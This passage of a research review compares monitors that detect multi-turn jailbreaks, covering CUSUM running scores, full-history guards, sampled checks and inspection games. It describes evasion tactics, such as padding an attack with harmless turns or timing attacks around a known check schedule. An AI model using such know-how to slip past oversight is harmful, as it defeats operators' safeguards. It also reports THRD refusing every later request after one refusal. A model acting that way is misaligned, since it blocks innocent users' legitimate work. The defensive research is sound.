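- shape the content of the answer,
- divert the conversation to a safer goal, or
- refuse.

For example, if a user asks for an invitation that leaves out one colleague, the monitor could have the model ask what the event is for. An innocent user loses a few seconds, and the answer gives the monitor more evidence for its next decision.

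TrajSafe runs on a model with 3 billion parameters. It learned when to step in from the results of simulated conversations, without labels for the right turn. At each turn in training, the software tried several possible instructions and continued the conversation from each one. It then scored every finished conversation with

R = ½(1 − h) + ½s,

where h is the harmfulness of the conversation, from 0 to 1, and s rewards restraint. With a malicious user, s is 1 if the monitor intervened once or twice, and it falls by 0.3 for each further intervention. It is 0 if the monitor never intervened. With a harmless user, s is 1 for staying silent and below 0.3 otherwise. So if a malicious conversation ends with no harm after two interventions, the monitor scores 1, and after four it scores 0.7.

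To test it, Guo and colleagues had a language model play the user in 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios, following plans of about four steps. A separate classifier judged whether the chat model gave a harmful answer. The table compares TrajSafe with OpenAI's GPT OSS Safeguard, which read the conversation before each reply and was the guardrail that left the fewest harmful conversations.

| Chat model | Measure | No monitor | GPT OSS Safeguard | TrajSafe |
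|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Malicious conversations with a harmful answer | 86.4% | 29.5% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless conversations with a refusal | 8.9% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Malicious conversations with a harmful answer | 42.4% | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmless conversations with a refusal | 21.2% | 62.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Malicious conversations with a harmful answer | 14.4% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
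| GPT-5-mini | Harmless conversations with a refusal | 12.3% | 53.4% | 15.1% |

TrajSafe prevented more harm than the guardrail and added only one to four refusals among the 146 harmless conversations. It intervened on 27% to 40% of turns with malicious users and on about 5% of turns with harmless ones. It also added less delay than the guardrail. With Llama, the average turn took 12.9 seconds with TrajSafe, 18.3 with the guardrail and 9.6 with no monitor.

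The comparison is less favourable to TrajSafe as a detector than it looks. When the guardrail flagged a message, the researchers added a general warning to the chat model's instructions instead of blocking the reply. With Llama, the guardrail flagged 76% of turns in malicious conversations, yet 30% of those conversations still produced a harmful answer. The weakness often seems to have been the warning rather than the detection. TrajSafe's instructions are specific to the conversation, which may explain much of its advantage. Blocking every flagged turn would have prevented more harmful answers but annoyed even more harmless users.

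False alarms were also more common outside TrajSafe's own test. It intervened on about 13% of questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam, sometimes because it mistook a medical exam question for a request for personal advice. Llama's score fell by only 0.4 points, so most of these interventions did little damage, but blocking the answers instead would have made the model fail about one question in eight.

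On scenarios from another dataset, AgentHarm, TrajSafe cut the share of harmful conversations with Llama from 73% to 15%. But the simulated users followed fixed plans, and none tried to work out how the monitor behaved. Guo and colleagues say attackers may develop ways around it. TrajSafe also has to decide before the chat model replies, so unlike TurnGate, it can't check whether the model followed its instruction.

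## Can a running score replace rereading the conversation?

A single running total can replace rereading only if each turn of an attack carries some evidence of harm. If the turns look harmless separately and are harmful only in combination, the monitor needs to store more than a total or reread the conversation.

A monitor keeps a running score by reading each turn once, giving it a number and updating a small stored summary. It reads no more than a per-turn check does, and the summary remains even if the application deletes messages that the user withdraws.

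With prefix caching, though, rereading everything in the twenty-turn example costs only about twice as much as a per-turn check, so an operator shouldn't give up much detection to avoid it.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The obvious summary, an average of the turn scores, doesn't work. If a monitor blocks at 0.7 and every turn scores 0.5, the average is still 0.5 after twenty turns. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it, so persistence never counts against the user.

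Adding avoids this problem. The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for spotting the moment when a stream of measurements changes. The rule is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with G₀ = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a threshold h. The evidence from turn t is

ℓₜ = log( p₁(sₜ) / p₀(sₜ) ),

where sₜ is the turn's score, p₁ is how common that score is in attacks and p₀ is how common it is in harmless conversations. The evidence is positive if the score is more typical of attacks. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening doesn't earn the user credit to spend later.

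The table shows two attacks with a threshold of 3. Attack A opens with two harmless turns, and each later turn gives weak evidence of an attack. The turns in Attack B look just like ordinary ones.

| Turn | Evidence, attack A | Total, attack A | Evidence, attack B | Total, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | +0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 1.0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
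| 5 | +0.7 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | +0.6 | 2.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | +0.5 | 3.3 (alarm) | +0.4 | 0.4 |

Even the most suspicious turn in attack A is only about twice as common in attacks as in harmless conversations, so a per-turn check would be unlikely to flag it, but CUSUM's running total triggers an alarm at turn 8. In attack B the total never gets near the threshold, and more turns of the same kind wouldn't bring it there.

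### When adding loses information

Adding up the messages' scores loses no information in the earlier example of seven independent messages, each five times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. Each message contributes log 5, or about 1.61, and the total is 11.3, which is the logarithm of the factor a monitor would get by reading all seven together.

For real conversations, let H again be the event that the user is pursuing a harmful goal. The total evidence can still be written as a sum over turns, but each term depends on the turns before it:

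log( P(m₁, …, mₙ | H) / P(m₁, …, mₙ | not H) ) = Σ log( P(mₜ | m₁, …, mₜ₋₁, H) / P(mₜ | m₁, …, mₜ₋₁, not H) ).

A scorer that reads one turn at a time can't use earlier messages to interpret the current one. In the surprise-party attack, an email to everyone except Dana is weak evidence alone, but much stronger after a cake recipe for thirty and a search for free rooms. This weakness comes from scoring each turn in isolation, so a monitor can still add up scores that take the history into account.

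Among all rules that run for at least γ observations on average before a false alarm, CUSUM has the smallest average delay in the worst case (*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, 2022). This classical optimality result assumes that the observations are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another after it. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes weaker results for dependent observations, which hold only in the limit as false alarms become rare. Turns in a conversation depend on each other, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each observation relates to the past.

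For a running score to work in a chat monitor, the evidence from each turn, ℓₜ, must be negative on average in harmless conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. If scores have the same distribution on attack turns and harmless turns, p₁ equals p₀ and every ℓₜ is zero, so the running score can't detect the attack.

Even with the right drift, the best possible rule can be too slow. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly log γ divided by the average evidence per attack turn, where γ is the average number of turns between false alarms. Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 turns, or about one harmless twenty-turn conversation in fifty. CUSUM then takes about 14 attack turns on average to raise an alarm if attack turns average 0.5 in evidence, and about 138 if they average 0.05. Both delays are longer than the median decomposition attack in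 the Oxford benchmark, which has seven parts.

Corll tested a filter with a related formula, which starts with the most suspicious turn's score and raises it based mainly on the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern and the variety of patterns matched. The patterns are fixed phrases, such as claims that an administrator has approved a request, so the filter needs no language model. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations, but most of the attacks were assembled from sentences in the same categories that the filter looks for. It caught no attacks in two other datasets, one of them Crescendo-style, because those attacks don't use such phrases.

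### The August 2026 audit

CUSUM did no better than chance in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026). The audit used decomposition attacks in 1,000 four-turn conversations with each of six open models, and 2,526 of the 6,000 conversations ended in a successful jailbreak. CUSUM flagged 306 of those (12.1%) and 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%). Flagging the same number of conversations at random would have caught about 13.8% of the jailbreaks.

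Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to missing drift. Each turn was polite and harmless on its own, so its score stayed in the normal range and the total kept returning to zero, as in attack B. They conclude the optimality guarantee didn't apply. This is good evidence against adding up single-turn scores that carry no signal.

This result is much weaker evidence about monitors that read the accumulated text. The paper in one place describes its monitor as applied to the whole conversation so far, but its formula takes the evidence from a "turn-level scorer", and its explanation of the failure depends on turn-level scoring. The framework that Pratap and colleagues adapted judged the accumulated text, and its developers reported stopping 93% of attacks in DecomposedHarm, the dataset behind the Oxford benchmark. That framework didn't specify how to accumulate evidence, so Pratap and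 colleagues added CUSUM. They suggest that the subtasks in DecomposedHarm were more suspicious individually, which may explain part of the gap. The full-history monitors in the Oxford benchmark also caught about 95% of such attacks.

Other features of the audit make its numbers hard to generalise:

- The 3,474 other conversations appear to be failed attacks, so 15.1% isn't a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. An alarm on a failed attack may well be useful.
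- Half the conversations used a keyword scorer and half a language model, and the paper gives only the combined result. A keyword scorer would naturally miss polite requests.
- Alarm rates ranged from 0.6% of conversations with one model to 26.8% with another. Pooling them could hide some ability to tell successful attacks from failed ones within a model.
- Four turns leave little time to accumulate. With a threshold of 3, each turn would need average evidence of 0.75.

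### Taking the evidence from a model that has read the history

CUSUM can work when each score it adds reflects the earlier turns. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of the chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, after it had read the conversation up to the user's newest message. They compressed that activity to 69 numbers per turn, converted those to a risk score and added up the scores with CUSUM.

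If the total is suspicious but below the threshold, a small network simulates the next three turns eight times with attack-like messages and eight times with harmless ones. A large gap between the two sets of totals triggers an early alarm.

Across three datasets, SafeDream reached an AUC of 0.908 to 0.915 and wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. On average, it raised the alarm a little over one turn before the model first gave a harmful answer. Five guards that judged each turn separately had AUCs of 0.650 to 0.818, and on average their alarms came after the harmful answer. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from CUSUM, because SafeDream also used a different source of evidence and had its own training.

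This design still rereads the conversation, but it uses the processing the chat model has to do anyway to write a reply, so getting the evidence takes little extra computation. Like ADTGuard, though, the design suits companies that run their own models.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, September 2026) supports the idea that this activity contains evidence from earlier turns. Husieva and Alvarez recorded the activity of three small models during Crescendo and two other kinds of attack. For each model, they took the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless conversations as a "direction", then measured how well it separated new harmful conversations from new harmless ones.

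Separation improved from the early turns to the late ones. More explicit late requests could explain this improvement, but separation generally got worse when the researchers gave the models the final message without its history. The history therefore adds information that the newest message lacks. Pasting the whole conversation into one message also generally reduced separation.

This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, who found that a model's internal representation of a Crescendo reply looked less harmful when more of the conversation came before the reply. But they examined the reply with a probe trained on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got their best results with directions learned from multi-turn conversations. Operators would do better to train a probe on the kind of conversation it will monitor.

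Even then, a probe may miss new attack methods. Directions learned from one type of attack transferred unevenly to the others, and transferred worst when X-Teaming was involved. The directions for harmfulness were only weakly related to those that separated successful attacks from failed ones, so a model may represent a conversation as harmful and still comply. The study is correlational and didn't test a defence.

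### Storing the turns and relating them

Another option is to store a description of each message, rather than a single total, and have a small network compare the descriptions. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built a two-level detector. The first level encodes each message separately as a summary of 768 numbers. The second level relates the summaries to each other and can also use the encodings of individual words.

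The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Relates summaries, without looking back at words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading the last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

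The comparison with averaging is the most informative because both versions use the same type of encoder and the same training data. Relating the messages to each other instead of averaging raised recall by 16.5 points and lowered the false-positive rate.

The detector's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues removed overlapping conversations, but the detector had still trained on similar types of attack and on ordinary chats from some of the same collections. Many of the safe test conversations also came from different collections than the harmful ones, so differences in style could have helped the detector tell them apart. Only 94 of the 5,856 jailbreaks came from a dataset built around splitting up a harmful request, so the result mainly covers escalation and misleading framing.

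The detector can keep its memory small only by giving up some accuracy. Storing summaries of 24 messages takes about 18,000 numbers, but storing enough to look back at individual words takes up to 4.7 million. Encoding the messages separately still saves computation, because comparing every token with every other across 24 full messages takes 24 times as many comparisons as comparing tokens only within their own message. The detector reads only the first 256 tokens of each message and keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve turns.

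A more compact memory can also work, but a good guard that reads the full text may still beat it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tracked how far a conversation drifted from its opening topic, how much sensitive information it had accumulated and whether the model was refusing less. A fixed weighted sum of these three signals reached an AUC of only about 0.60 on synthetic conversations. A trained network, CRA-Net, reached 0.919 on a separate set of 972 three-turn conversations with attacks written by people. On that same set, a small Qwen3Guard model reading the full transcript scored 0.997, while a small Llama Guard 3 model scored 0.695. The choice of guard mattered more than whether the monitor reread the text. Rereading three turns also takes very little compute.

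### THRD: a running score that still rereads

THRD combines a running score with a fresh reading of the conversation. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use prompted language models to make three judgements:

- how risky the present turn is, from 1 to 5;
- whether the conversation as a whole shows harmful intent;
- whether the model's own reply may help the user towards harm.

The score for turn i is

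Fᵢ = Rᵢ + (1 − (Rᵢ − 1)/4) × √(αJₕ² + βJᵣ²),

where Rᵢ is the risk of the present turn, and Jₕ and Jᵣ are the judgements of the history and the reply from the previous turn. Each J is zero if the judgement was "safe" and a fixed positive number otherwise, and α and β are weights. The history counts in full when the present turn looks harmless (Rᵢ = 1), by half when Rᵢ = 3 and not at all when Rᵢ = 5, because such a turn is alarming enough already. THRD adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three turns. Up to 2.0 the model answers normally, up to 3.5 it answers under safety instructions, and above that it refuses. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

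Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models with X-Teaming and Tempest, automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. Attack success rates ranged from 73% to 100% without a defence, and THRD reduced them to between 0.2% and 4.0%. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each helped protect Llama 3 8B from X-Teaming.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
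| Full THRD | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Without the judgement of replies | 17.1% |
| Without the judgement of the present turn | 25.4% |
| Without the judgement of the history | 26.1% |
| Without the judgements of history and replies | 33.3% |

The version without the history judgement is close to a true running score. It stopped most attacks, but about sixteen times as many succeeded as with the full system. In a separate test with Tempest, shuffling the history made little difference. The attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. The content of the earlier turns seems to have mattered more than their order.

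THRD also takes about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other, mostly because the history judgement analyses the full conversation. Ma and colleagues suggest compressing the history or updating the analysis step by step, but they didn't test either.

With permanent refusal, one mistaken refusal would block every later request in the conversation, the same lockout as in AWS's banana example. The published tests don't measure how often this happens. The test for excessive refusals uses single harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. THRD raised refusals on these by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%.

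### PsychoPass and the problem of length

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) classifies a conversation by how it moves rather than by what it contains. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so the conversation becomes a path. A classifier then uses features of that path, such as its total length, the distance from start to finish and how long it keeps moving in one direction.

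The researchers generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks and had the classifier predict which ones would succeed. It reached an AUC of 0.991, but it relied almost entirely on the number of turns. Failed attacks used all eight allowed turns, whereas successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. Removing the turn count from the features made no difference, because the length of the path still reflected the number of turns.

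Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the 2,926 attacks that lasted at least six turns and cut each to exactly six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimated that length accounted for about 95% of the original signal, measured as squared separation between the two groups. About 30% of the attacks the classifier predicted would succeed actually did, compared with 22% of all attacks in the set.

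With only the first two turns, PsychoPass did somewhat better than chance (AUC 0.61), while Llama Guard 4 was at chance even with the first four. The comparison favours PsychoPass, because its classifier was trained to predict which attacks succeed, whereas Llama Guard was built to recognise harmful content. The experiment also included no harmless conversations, so it doesn't show that PsychoPass can tell an attacker from an ordinary user.

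Length can distort other tests too. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik found that in CoSafe, a published set of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one. A program that only counted turns would get a perfect score. An operator should check how well turn count alone performs on the same data before trusting any detector that tracks conversations over time.

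### A simple threshold can be enough

If a monitor already reads the whole conversation at each turn, accumulating its scores may add little. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single fixed threshold with "e-valuators" on the same scores. E-valuators are sequential hypothesis tests that learn what scores to expect at each step and combine the evidence over time.

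To set the threshold, the operator collects n safe conversations and counts how many, k, would trigger an alarm at any turn. The operator then picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate per conversation. With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, at most 49 may trigger an alarm. Averaged over possible calibration sets, the false-alarm rate on new safe conversations then stays within 5%, provided they resemble the ones used for calibration. Attackers can't break this guarantee by changing their methods, since it concerns only safe conversations, but a change in how ordinary people use the product could.

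Schirmer and colleagues tested sequential tests and simple thresholds on conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. Llama Guard scored each conversation up to each turn. One of the sequential tests caught the largest share of harmful conversations, but the simple thresholds raised alarms earlier. No method caught more than 80%. On a set of single replies, scored by a model trained for that task, the simple thresholds caught more harmful replies than any other method and missed very few. Better scores mattered more than a more elaborate rule for combining them.

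This doesn't show that a threshold on single-turn scores would work, because Llama Guard reread the history at every turn. A plain CUSUM on those full-history scores could even do harm, since a suspicious phrase at turn 2 would raise every later score and so be counted repeatedly.

### Attackers who adapt

Of these designs, only THRD faced live attackers that could respond to its refusals.

| Design | How earlier turns affect the score | Attacks in the test |
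|---|---|---|
| CUSUM in the August audit | Total of single-turn scores | Public attack material, not adapted to the monitor |
| Corll's formula | Highest score plus persistence | Mostly assembled from existing sentences |
| SafeDream | Chat model's internal activity, then CUSUM | Three existing datasets |
| Two-level detector | Stored encodings of messages | Existing and synthetic conversations |
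| CRA-Net | Three tracked signals | Synthetic and human-written conversations |
| PsychoPass | Path of embeddings | Crescendo adapted to the chat model, with no monitor in place |
| Calibrated threshold | Llama Guard rereads the history | Recorded conversations |
| THRD | Running score plus rereading | X-Teaming and Tempest, with THRD in place |

Even the attacks used to test THRD were not optimised against its prompts or scoring formula, and Ma and colleagues say that attacks optimised this way might work better. They also expect THRD to have more trouble with attacks that spread harmful intent over many more turns, since it caught nearly all of the tested attacks within three turns.

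An attacker who knew that a monitor used CUSUM could add harmless turns to keep the total low. If a request worth −0.5 follows every request worth +0.5, the total never rises above 0.5, however long the attack lasts. Full-history monitors performed fairly well against a mild form of this tactic in the Oxford benchmark. An operator using a running total could limit how much a harmless turn subtracts, but this would cause more false alarms in long conversations.

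## What do sampled checks catch?

Checking a random share of turns usually catches someone who repeats an obvious attack many times. It misses most one-off attacks and nearly all attacks whose parts look harmless separately. Sampling works much better against these split attacks if each check covers the conversation from the start.

No published experiment seems to compare sampling rates on multi-turn attacks, so the detection rates in this section are calculations. The Oxford benchmark could provide measurements with little extra work, because Pramod and colleagues stored all their monitors' scores and plan to publish them. Anyone could then delete 90% of the scores at random and count how many attacks the monitors still flag.

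### Turns that reveal the attack

Let p be the share of turns that the operator checks, chosen at random, and let r be the chance that a check flags a revealing turn when it reads one. The monitor then flags a single revealing turn with probability pr. If a conversation has k such turns and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − pr)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the monitor catches a single revealing turn 9% of the time and at least one of five such turns 38% of the time. If an account repeats a one-turn attack ten times, the monitor has a 61% chance of catching it at least once. That may be enough to ban the account eventually, but on average about ten attacks get through before the first flag.

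A better monitor barely helps at this sampling rate, since even a perfect one would catch a single revealing turn only 10% of the time. A monitor that used little compute, read every turn and caught 60% of the revealing ones would do far better.

The formula is optimistic because a monitor's errors usually aren't independent. If a disguise fools the monitor once, it will probably fool it again. In the extreme case, the monitor recognises a share r of attacks every time and never recognises the others. The chance of catching an attack with k revealing turns is then

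r × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ).

For ten repetitions this gives 59%, close to the earlier 61%, because the monitor reads only about one of the ten. After a hundred repetitions the first formula gives more than 99.9%, but the second never exceeds 90%. Real monitors also consistently miss some attacks. The Claude Opus 4.6 monitor that missed half of the SLEIGHT-Bench attacks missed them in all ten trials. The uniformly polite attacks in the audit by Pratap and colleagues are another example, and reading more of their turns one at a time would mostly add false alarms.

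Sampling reduces false alarms. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, checking a random 10% of turns instead of all of them cuts the share of harmless twenty-turn conversations flagged from about 18% to about 2%. The operator could give up some of this reduction to set a more sensitive threshold.

### Attacks that only the combination reveals

Suppose a monitor reads only sampled turns and must see all k parts of a decomposition attack to recognise it. If each turn is sampled independently with probability p, the monitor sees every part with probability pᵏ, even if it stores the sampled turns and compares them. At a 10% sampling rate, that is one in a thousand for three parts and one in ten million for seven, the median number in the Oxford benchmark. To have an even chance of seeing all seven, the operator would have to sample about 91% of turns.

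A monitor may not need every part, but the odds are still poor if any three of the seven are enough. A 10% sample would include at least three parts 2.6% of the time, and a 30% sample would do so 35% of the time.

If each sampled check reads the whole conversation up to that point, one check is enough, provided it comes late enough. Suppose the goal becomes recognisable at the fourth of seven requests, and the monitor can still prevent the harm by blocking the seventh reply. A check at any turn from the fourth to the seventh would then be enough, and a 10% sample has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of including one. In a twenty-turn conversation, sampling 10% of turns in this way uses about as many tokens as reading every turn once.

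The monitor can also miss an attack when it does check, so the true rate would be lower. Recall from the Oxford benchmark isn't a good value for r here. The full-history monitors caught about 95% of decomposition attacks, but they could flag an attack at any of their checks, and a single check gives the monitor only one chance.

### Sampling turns, conversations or accounts

An operator can also sample whole conversations, or choose some accounts and read everything they do. The table shows the chance of catching four kinds of attack under each of the three options at a 10% sampling rate. In each case, the monitor reads about a tenth of the text once. The calculations assume that the monitor's errors are independent and that it has a 90% chance of recognising an attack whenever it has the text it needs.

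| What the operator samples | One revealing turn | Five revealing turns in one conversation | Three harmless-looking parts in one conversation | A one-turn attack repeated in ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 9% | 38% | 0.1% | 61% |
| Whole conversations | 9% | 10% | 9% | 61% |
| Whole accounts | 9% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Sampling conversations is a good compromise for an operator who worries about decomposition attacks. It keeps the parts of an attack within a conversation together and still gives the operator many chances to catch a repeat attacker. Sampling accounts works less well against repeated attacks, because an account outside the sample can keep attacking without being checked. However, it lets a monitor compare a user's conversations. The operator should redraw the sample of accounts regularly so that no account stays outside it for long.

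Sampling turns instead of whole conversations also skews statistics. A twenty-turn conversation is twenty times as likely as a one-turn conversation to supply any given sampled turn, so an operator who uses sampled turns to describe "typical conversations" will over-represent long ones.

Product documentation isn't always clear about what is being sampled. AWS's *Create online evaluation*, a guide to a service that scores live agent traffic, describes the sampling rate as a percentage of "agent requests" in one place and of "sessions" in another. AWS's *SamplingConfig*, the technical reference for the same setting, describes it as a percentage of "agent traces" (logs of an agent's activity). Operators need to know which unit applies because a 10% sample of requests would seldom contain a whole decomposition attack. Microsoft makes the choice explicit by offering one evaluation that scores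 each trace independently and another that scores full conversations.

### Random and fixed schedules

A check can block an attack only if it happens after the attack becomes recognisable and before it is finished. A fixed schedule, such as checking every tenth message, spaces the checks evenly, while checks placed at random can cluster and leave long gaps. A third option is to divide the conversation into blocks of ten messages and check one random message in each.

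The table shows the chance that at least one check falls inside a window of a given length. The median window in the Oxford benchmark was two messages for prompt injection and ten for decomposition attacks. In the last column, the attacker knows the schedule and times the attack to avoid it, but can't tell when a random check has happened.

| Schedule | Window of 2 | Window of 5 | Window of 10 | Window of 5, attacker knows the schedule |
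|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth message | 20% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Each message with probability 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 41% |
| One random message in each block of ten | 20% | 48% | 84% | 44% |

Fixed checks work best against attackers who don't know about them, but they miss short attacks timed to avoid them. Random checks within blocks of turns keep most of the benefit of even spacing and are hard to predict, so they are probably the best default for blocking attacks.

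Predictable check times matter less when the operator only wants to find out about attacks afterwards. If each check reads the full history, the next scheduled check will find an attack that finished between two checks. An attacker could end the conversation before that check, but the operator can cover this case by adding a check after the conversation goes quiet.

Some evidence suggests that no single interval suits every conversation, although it comes from agents that need help rather than from attackers. *Cadence* (2026) had GPT-5.2 review a GPT-5-mini coding agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and give it guidance. As the interval grew, the success rate on the 145 tasks that the agent could solve alone and the rate on the 155 that it couldn't moved in opposite directions.

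### Checking risky conversations more often

An operator can check some conversations more often than others without reading more in total. Suppose a simple signal puts 5% of conversations in a risky group that contains 60% of attacks, and the operator can read 10% of all conversations. A uniform sample would include 10% of the attacks. Reading every conversation in the risky group uses half the budget, and the other half covers 5.3% of the rest. Together, these checks include 62% of the attacks.

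The gain depends on attackers still triggering the signal. If they all learn to stay out of the risky group, the sample includes only 5.3% of attacks, about half as many as a uniform sample would. The operator should therefore always check some random conversations that look ordinary, partly to notice when attacks start to appear among them.

Choosing a good signal is difficult. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes filters that select traffic by properties such as duration or token usage. These filters are easy to apply, but repeated refusals or a score from a monitor that uses little compute would probably be a better signal than length.

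*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared targeted and fixed checks for keeping agents on task. Targeted checks called a large model when events in the agent's work suggested a need, while fixed checks called the same model every 3, 5 or 7 steps. On the OSWorld tasks, even the best fixed interval cost substantially more for competitive accuracy. On the WebArena tasks, it cost more and was notably less accurate. The researchers think this is because WebArena tasks take only about ten steps, so fixed checks easily come too early or too late. Fixed checks would have the same problem with a short attack, but an attacker would also try to avoid the events that trigger targeted checks.

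### Sampling to learn what is happening

A sample of 10% can't block more than about 10% of one-off attacks. It can still give the operator a good idea of how common attacks are.

The service in the earlier example has 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, so a 10% sample would contain ten harmful conversations on average. The number would usually be between 4 and 16, which means a single day's estimate of the total could be from 40 to 160. Over a month, the estimate would usually be within about 11% of the true total. These estimates assume that reviewers can tell real cases from false alarms.

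The precision of an estimated rate depends mainly on the number of conversations sampled rather than the percentage. According to the monitoring company Fiddler, a sample of 5–20% is often as good as full coverage for following trends. That is plausible for a busy service, but a 10% sample from a small one may contain no attacks. Even if a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 30 a day for a service with 100,000 conversations a day.

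Most commercial tools that evaluate live AI traffic are meant for learning and send their results to dashboards. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (March 2026) announced one such service, whose console samples 10% of sessions by default and accepts any rate from 0.01% to 100%. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* recommends sampling and filters to keep costs manageable.

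Advice on how often to run safety checks is inconsistent. An example in *Production Tracing and Monitoring*, a guide to the open-source toolkit MLflow, runs a safety judge on 10% of traffic. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring* recommends checking all traffic for safety and security, but using lower rates for expensive checks such as complex language-model judges. Databricks' two recommendations conflict when the safety check is itself such a judge.

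Some tools also limit the number of checks, which can make the real sampling rate much lower than the setting. Microsoft's *Continuously evaluate your AI agents*, a guide to a preview feature in an older version of its platform, gives an example with a sampling rate of 100% and a limit of 250 evaluations an hour. At 100,000 agent runs a day, the service would evaluate about 6% of them, or 24% at the maximum limit of 1,000 an hour.

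Anthropic built Clio for learning from samples of conversations. The system summarises each sampled conversation, groups similar ones and has a language model describe each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Analysts can then look for kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to write a rule for. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at the time.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were generating search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts were making nearly the same request. Anthropic also ran Clio on targeted samples, such as conversations about the 2024 US elections. In safety runs, authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, but Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group.

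An operator can use the same kind of sample to measure what its everyday monitor misses. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample for concerning behaviour and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a group where users wanted novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison also revealed false alarms, including on résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. This method relies on the model's ratings being correct, so it can't reveal attacks that fool both the model and the classifiers.

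Clio is poorly suited to rare attacks. It finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. They also warn that it may miss harm spread subtly over requests to different models.

### Attackers who expect checks

Sampling can also discourage attacks if attackers are penalized when caught. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, which they first developed for arms-control treaties. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the simplest version, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. The first player breaks the rule if the inspector never inspects, but complies if the inspector always does, in which case the inspections waste money. Neither player can rely on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both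 choose at random.

Applied to a chat service, an attacker who gains l from a successful attack and loses f when caught breaks even at a sampling rate of

p = l / (r(l + f)).

With r = 0.9, the operator needs to check about 11% of attacks to deter an attacker who would lose nine times as much by getting caught as they would gain by succeeding, and 56% if the loss and gain are equal. If the loss is less than a ninth of the gain, even checking everything won't deter the attacker. Someone who can open a new free account in a minute loses very little from a ban, so sampling probably deters few determined attackers on a free chatbot. A company whose product depends on its account has much more to lose.

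*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect. The other player can count the inspections as they happen. The inspector's best strategy is to decide at random in each period whether to inspect, with a probability that depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. With one inspection for ten periods, and a penalty for a caught violation equal to the gain from an uncaught one, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability 1/11. If it is still unused, the probability is 1/10 in the second period, 1/9 in the third and so on.

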